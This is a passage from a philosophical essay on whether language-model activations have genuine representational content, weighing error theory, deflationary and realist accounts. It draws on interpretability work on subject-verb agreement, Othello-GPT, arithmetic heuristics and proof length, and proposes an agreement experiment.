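In BERT's top layers, the directions that worked came from the missing verb and not from the subject. The content may therefore also differ between layers, with early activations representing the subject's number and late ones representing a choice of verb. It is least plausible that the last activation represents the subject's number, because that activation only sets the scores of words.

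Boguraev and colleagues used control sentences without fillers, which suggest that the directions did more than favour a full stop. This is also evidence against a next-word reading, though for a different feature.

For contents about the world, Williams singles out an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023). They pushed activations away from the ones that matched a city's real coordinates, and the two models they tested became worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that both models had only learned to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have scored them on probable answers rather than true ones. Williams also notes that they altered only the match with geography and didn't compare it with the match to word statistics. The two matches could differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra.

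Researchers can also control what a network learns from. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, compares this to raising animals in controlled conditions. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study which representations training selects. For agreement, one could keep only a few uses of each irregular plural in the training text, none of which reveal its number, and then test whether d responds to "children" in a context that makes clear it is plural.

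### If nothing settles the content

An error theorist can argue from this difficulty that an activation represents a plural subject only if it has that content rather than another. If no fact about the network or its training favours the subject reading over its rivals, then the claim that it represents a plural subject is not true. This would most undermine explanations of mistakes. After "The key to the cabinets", the same activation would be false if read as representing a plural subject but true on another reading, and nothing would make it a misrepresentation.

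Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about determinate content as misguided once one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. This attitude is reasonable for "fly" and "frog food", which nearly always apply to the same things where frogs live. It is less reasonable for the suffix reading, which makes different predictions about sentences that any researcher can write.

Realists have a better reply, based on animal signals. A monkey's leopard alarm might mean "leopard", "dangerous animal on the ground" or "run into a tree". Biologists can use the alarm to explain why monkeys climb trees without choosing between these meanings, and they can count it as a false alarm when there is no predator at all. If a large dog sets it off, whether the alarm was a mistake may depend on which meaning it has, but the other explanations are still useful. An error theorist could answer that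 the alarms are relays too, and that biologists need only their causes and effects. That answer extends the scepticism to animals, and it relies on the claim that content explains nothing rather than the claim that content is indeterminate.

The content might also be definite but have no name in English. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly or fully "alien" contents, because their training differs so much from human learning. For instance, the value along d might track a class of phrases that nearly coincides with plural subjects but leaves out a few constructions. "The activation represents a plural subject" would then be strictly false, although the activation did represent something. An error theory could therefore be right that researchers' claims are false, even if networks do have content.

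Realists can explain agreement errors without settling every choice between readings. When a model prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets", where most writers would put "is", a high value along d is false on both the subject reading and the next-word reading. It is true only on the suffix reading, which researchers can test directly with irregular plurals.

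## Which tests would separate the accounts

Predictions are a better test than successful interventions, which don't decide between error theory, the deflationary view and realism because each can describe the result in its own terms. If saying that an activation represents a plural subject explains anything, someone who knows what it represents should be able to predict what the model will do in cases where the task gives no answer, without working through all the weights. The clearest example is the board game Othello, where the proposed content is a whole board and the rules determine what should follow from any arrangement of discs.

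### Boards that no game can reach

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. Before training, 93% of its top-ranked moves were illegal, and afterwards almost none were. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares when given the trained network's activations and 26% when given those of a network with random weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why these results aren't enough to show that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves,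 and the probe might have learned the rules from its labels and computed the board from that record.

Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour. They then took as many of the network's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board after the edit, against 2.68 for its original predictions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

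The boards that no game can reach matter most here, because Othello-GPT's task doesn't determine what the network should do with them. The task is to predict which moves may follow a list of moves, and no list of legal moves leads to these boards. Someone who thinks the activations represent the board can still predict the network's whole set of moves by applying the rules of Othello to the edited board. This prediction was nearly always right.

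The edits may take the network outside its normal range. This was a weakness of some experiments on grammar, where an abnormal state could easily swap one verb for another because there were only two to choose from. It matters less here because an abnormal state is unlikely to produce the right handful of moves out of sixty.

Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to find the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that they needed it because they had looked for the wrong content. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was 75% accurate at best, but one that classified them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty reached 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so finding its colour means combining that label with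 whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

Nanda and his co-authors could then change a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer, with 0.10 errors per board. This largely answers the worry that the probe itself was working out captures, since a linear probe has little capacity to do so. The result is also a warning for studies of grammar, because the content that worked was not what an observer of the board would have named first.

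A network can encode the Othello board without using it to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can find the board even in a one-layer network, but that only deeper networks use it to make predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work. But these features could still be unused, as they are in the one-layer network.

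### Many local rules

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to use a single procedure to find legal moves everywhere on the board, as a person can by starting from an empty square and looking along each line. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (a single unit of a feed-forward network) that follows a much narrower rule. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other rules have to correct its errors.

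Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons in several layers at once with their trees. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

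Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons associated with one way of making a square legal, such as trapping discs along a particular diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when the square was legal for that reason, and in 0.76% of cases when it was legal for a different reason. The tenfold difference is good evidence for the rules, but 7.7% is low, and they infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

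These findings count against a single tidy algorithm more than against a middle level. The trees test the state of squares, such as whether E2 is "mine", so the explanation still goes from moves to a board and from the board to legal moves. Even if each neuron is a relay, as an error theorist can say, we need the board to explain how hundreds of these relays fit together. The trees did about as well when given the board that probes read from the activations as when given the true board. A sharper test would use only positions where the two boards differ. If the neurons followed the probes' board in those positions, the network would be acting on a mistaken board.

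Nanda and his co-authors found that late in the game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Some of its moves may therefore come from shortcuts that need only part of the board. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors, so the shortcuts have not replaced that representation.

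Language models seem to use even less of a unifying procedure for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how two versions of Llama 3 and two older models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They describe the method as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each raise the scores of some possible answers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 because the numbers in the prompt end in 6 and 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 165. Each neuron raises the scores of several numbers, but 158 is the only one whose score all three raise.

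Nikankin and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5%, to answer correctly. They could assign 91% of these neurons to some type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 points on prompts where the rule applied and by less on others. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves. They also note that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and that a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

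A middle level still exists here between the task of subtraction and the list of weights, but it consists of many rules with different contents, whereas one formula accounted for the small network that added modulo 113. Agreement in language models could also rely on many rules. One neuron might respond to "keys" and another to "these", each adding a little to the score of "are", while no state carried the subject's number. An experiment with only one construction might miss this, because the rules that matter for that construction could together look like a single feature.

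### Good predictions without the expected model

A network may also predict very well without the quantities a scientist would use to explain the same data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that summarised its answers.

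Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues searched for a force formula on five samples of solar systems and got five different ones, none of them Newton's. One was a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and left out distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, calls the reason for the failure unclear.

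They tested networks trained on Othello in a similar way. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on a small set of labelled games, and examined the labels it gave to other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that learned the same labels with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not helped the transformer treat identical boards alike, and had apparently made it worse at telling different boards apart.

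The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reproduce the whole board, its output often had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

This result is mostly compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who edited a network while it did the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues instead trained networks on a new task and examined what carried over. A network could use the board to find legal moves without relying on it to learn arbitrary labels. The result still bears on content, because in training, distinguishing two boards improves the network's prediction at a given point only if the difference affects the next move. "These moves are legal" is therefore a rival to "this is the board" as the content of the representation, much as a prediction of the next verb is a rival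 to the subject's number.

Whether a network has the expected middle level can also depend on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games didn't have this problem. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. That description is reasonable for the version trained on random games, if "the rules" can mean a large collection of partial ones, but it doesn't hold for every network that mostly plays legal moves.

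Even the version trained on random games makes mistakes that researchers could use to test the accounts. Cao and colleagues found that by move 58 it puts 7.1% of its probability on illegal moves, although its single most probable move is almost always legal. Researchers could check whether these illegal moves would have been legal on the board that a probe reads from the activations. If so, the network has represented the board incorrectly, and if not, the error arises later. Cao and colleagues show that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves, but they leave causal tests to future work.

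*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games that would allow another test. The games use the same board but can differ in which moves are legal and which discs change colour, so the same sequence of moves can lead to different positions. If a network trained on several of these games had different activations for the same moves under different rules, and its outputs depended on that difference, it would be using more than a record of the moves.

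### Measuring the gain

With Othello, the gain from describing a board is obvious. For grammar the gain will probably be smaller, so a way to measure it would help. Voita and Titov's description length, a measure for probes, is a starting point. In one version, a sender transmits a few labels in full to a receiver who has the activations, and both train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, and both retrain. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

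Suppose that there are 1,000 labels, "singular" or "plural", in equal numbers. Without a probe they cost 1,000 bits. With a trained network's activations, the first 100 might cost 1 bit each, the next 100 an average of 0.3 bits and the remaining 800 an average of 0.1 bits:

100 + 30 + 80 = 210 bits

If the probe learned more slowly from an untrained network, the later batches might take 0.8 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 500 bits. The difference of 290 bits would measure how much easier training made it to read number from the activations.

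This doesn't yet measure how much a representation explains, because the labels describe English sentences rather than the network's behaviour. A better message would list the verbs the network produces, including after interventions. A description of the network is then worth having if it shortens the message by more than the description's length, which is Dennett's criterion with interventions included.

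Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the length of a proof instead. They trained 151 small networks to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy. One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million), which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

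Shorter proofs use facts about how the network works. It has one layer with one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. So if 40 and 43 are both in the sequence, 43 gets about 40 times the weight of 40. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest usually wins. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These are the average results for three kinds of proof:

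| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the way attention increases with size | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as much, which is good evidence that the description behind it is correct. The third guarantees less because its description is only approximate, and a proof must assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. These errors can add up until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Some proofs of similar length approximated the attention pattern by size alone, and they tended to guarantee more for networks whose attention was closer to this pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats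 these proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

Proof length can show that a middle level is worth having, but it doesn't favour content over relays. The proofs depend on how attention varies from one input to another, and they would be just as long if nobody took the activations to be about numbers. The networks Gross and colleagues studied were also much simpler than language models, with one layer, no feed-forward parts and a toy task. For agreement, description length is the more practical measure.

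### A study of agreement

Gauthier holds in *Multi-level models of language comprehension in the mind and brain* that a claim about representation has to state both what the state is about (its content) and what function it serves (its computational role). A study of grammatical agreement should therefore specify both in advance. The content could be "the subject of this clause is plural", and the role could be to favour the plural form of any word that has to agree with the subject. The researchers should also say what the state will not affect, such as verb tense.

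Researchers would next look for a single direction d in one layer, using only sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and swapping in values only from real sentences. They would run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. An untrained network can't do subject-verb agreement, so if its direction also passed the later tests, the search method would be responsible for that result. They would not adjust d after this stage.

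The tests would then go beyond the original sentences to include irregular plurals and rare nouns, relative clauses and questions, and pairs of words such as "has" and "have". They would also include French, where "Les clés du placard" takes *sont* rather than *est*. In the same model, the direction found in English should work for French without refitting. In a second model the activations mean something different, so the researchers would have to find a new direction from the original English construction. That direction should succeed and fail on the same tests as the first.

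The most informative cases are those in which the content would be false without any intervention. Suppose a model sometimes prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets". If the model reads from left to right, later words can't change its activations for these five, so researchers can measure d once and test two continuations. In the first, they compare the model's preference for "is" and "are". In the second, they add "turned by", which doesn't reveal number, and compare "itself" with "themselves". If d carries the subject's number and is wrongly high, the model should tend to prefer both "are" and "themselves", and lowering d should correct both. If d only passes information to the verb, lowering it won't change the model's choice of pronoun.

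Misleading nouns might cause the two mistakes separately, so it isn't enough to show that the mistakes occur together. The same correction has to fix both. The researchers should also look at errors where d has the right value. If d has the proposed content, the fault in those cases should lie in a later layer, and changing d should not be the natural repair.

To measure the gain, they could compare predictors of the model's choices over, say, 100,000 swaps spread across these tests. Half of the swaps would come from sentences whose subject has the same number, and should change nothing, while the other half should reverse the choice. The figures below are invented:

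| Predictor | Choices predicted correctly | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 50% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Representation | 90% | 32,768 | 46,900 | 79,668 |
| Full network | 100% | 16 billion | 0 | 16 billion |

The task-only predictor gives the form that English requires. It can't take the swaps into account, so it does no better than chance, and each choice takes a full bit to encode. The representational predictor uses the subject's number after the swap. When it is right 90% of the time, each choice takes about 0.47 bits. Specifying d takes another 32,768 bits if d is a list of 4,096 numbers with 8 bits each. Both predictors need the same account of English grammar, which the table leaves out. The full network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, and it predicts perfectly only because using it amounts to running the experiment.

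On these figures the representation is worth stating, but it wouldn't be in a small study. It saves about 0.53 bits per choice, so it takes about 62,000 swaps to save as many bits as are needed to specify d.

An error theorist can propose a relay, which is a stronger competitor than the task alone. The relay uses the same direction but predicts only that a high value favours "are" over "is". If this pair of verbs accounts for a fifth of the swaps and the relay predicts nothing about the rest, it needs 122,148 bits in total, more than the task-only predictor. But after seeing the results, the error theorist can add the other words to the relay's outputs using a few hundred bits, which would make the extended relay almost as short as the representation. Description length can therefore show how useful d is, but the case for content depends on who predicted the other effects before seeing them.

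### What each account predicts

The idle-content version of error theory makes the clearest prediction, which is that citing the content will not help. The study could also refute the version that denies separable states by finding one.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | The task and the relays already found predict new cases as well as the proposed content does. Wrong verbs and wrong pronouns have separate causes. | The content, fixed in advance, predicts effects on new constructions, on French and on pronouns that the relay description missed. |
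| Deflationary view | d is a real part of the computation and has stable effects. The best gloss on it depends on what the researcher wants to explain. | The model uses unrelated directions in different sentences, so there is no single vehicle to gloss. Less decisively, one content predicts better than every rival whatever the researcher's purpose. |
| Realism | One content predicts the effects of d in all the tests. When d is wrong, correcting it corrects the verb and the pronoun together. | d works only on the original construction, works equally well in an untrained network, or has no connection with the model's mistakes. |

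Mixed results are more likely than results that all favor one account. If d controlled English verbs in every construction but had no effect on pronouns, "plural subject" would be too broad a label, and "relay for verbs" would be a better description. If d controlled both verbs and pronouns in English but not in French, a realist could still claim that it represents number in English. Narrowing the claim in this way is legitimate if the narrower claim then predicts something new, such as the results for a second English model.

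Error theory would gain the most support from a result like the findings on arithmetic. Researchers might find one direction for prepositional phrases, another for relative clauses and a third for pronouns, with none affecting the sentences the others handle. The model would still have a middle level made up of separate rules. But "the model represents the subject's number" would be false if it meant that a single state did so, even if probes had found number everywhere.

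If the fixed content passed every test, the idle-content version would be seriously weakened. Its defenders could no longer say that the known relays did the same job. They would have to propose a broader relay that responded to plural subjects in any construction and favoured every form that agrees with them.

### What no experiment could settle

That broader relay would predict all the same choices as the representation, because it uses the same conditions and effects. Error theorists and realists could still disagree about whether a high value of d is false when the subject is singular, but they would expect the same verb, the same pronoun and the same effect from lowering d.

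Experiments also can't establish that content depends on a network's history, because the untrained duplicate that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine would give the same results as the trained network in every test. Records of training could show why the trained network has this direction, and retraining on altered text could show what made it useful. But neither would settle whether past usefulness can make a present state true or false, which depends on what representation is.

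The study also could not distinguish between contents that apply to exactly the same sentences. Egan can let the choice among them depend on the researcher's interests, while a realist may insist that one is correct or accept that the real content is less specific than any of them. Egan and the realist could design the study together and register the same predictions while still disagreeing about this.
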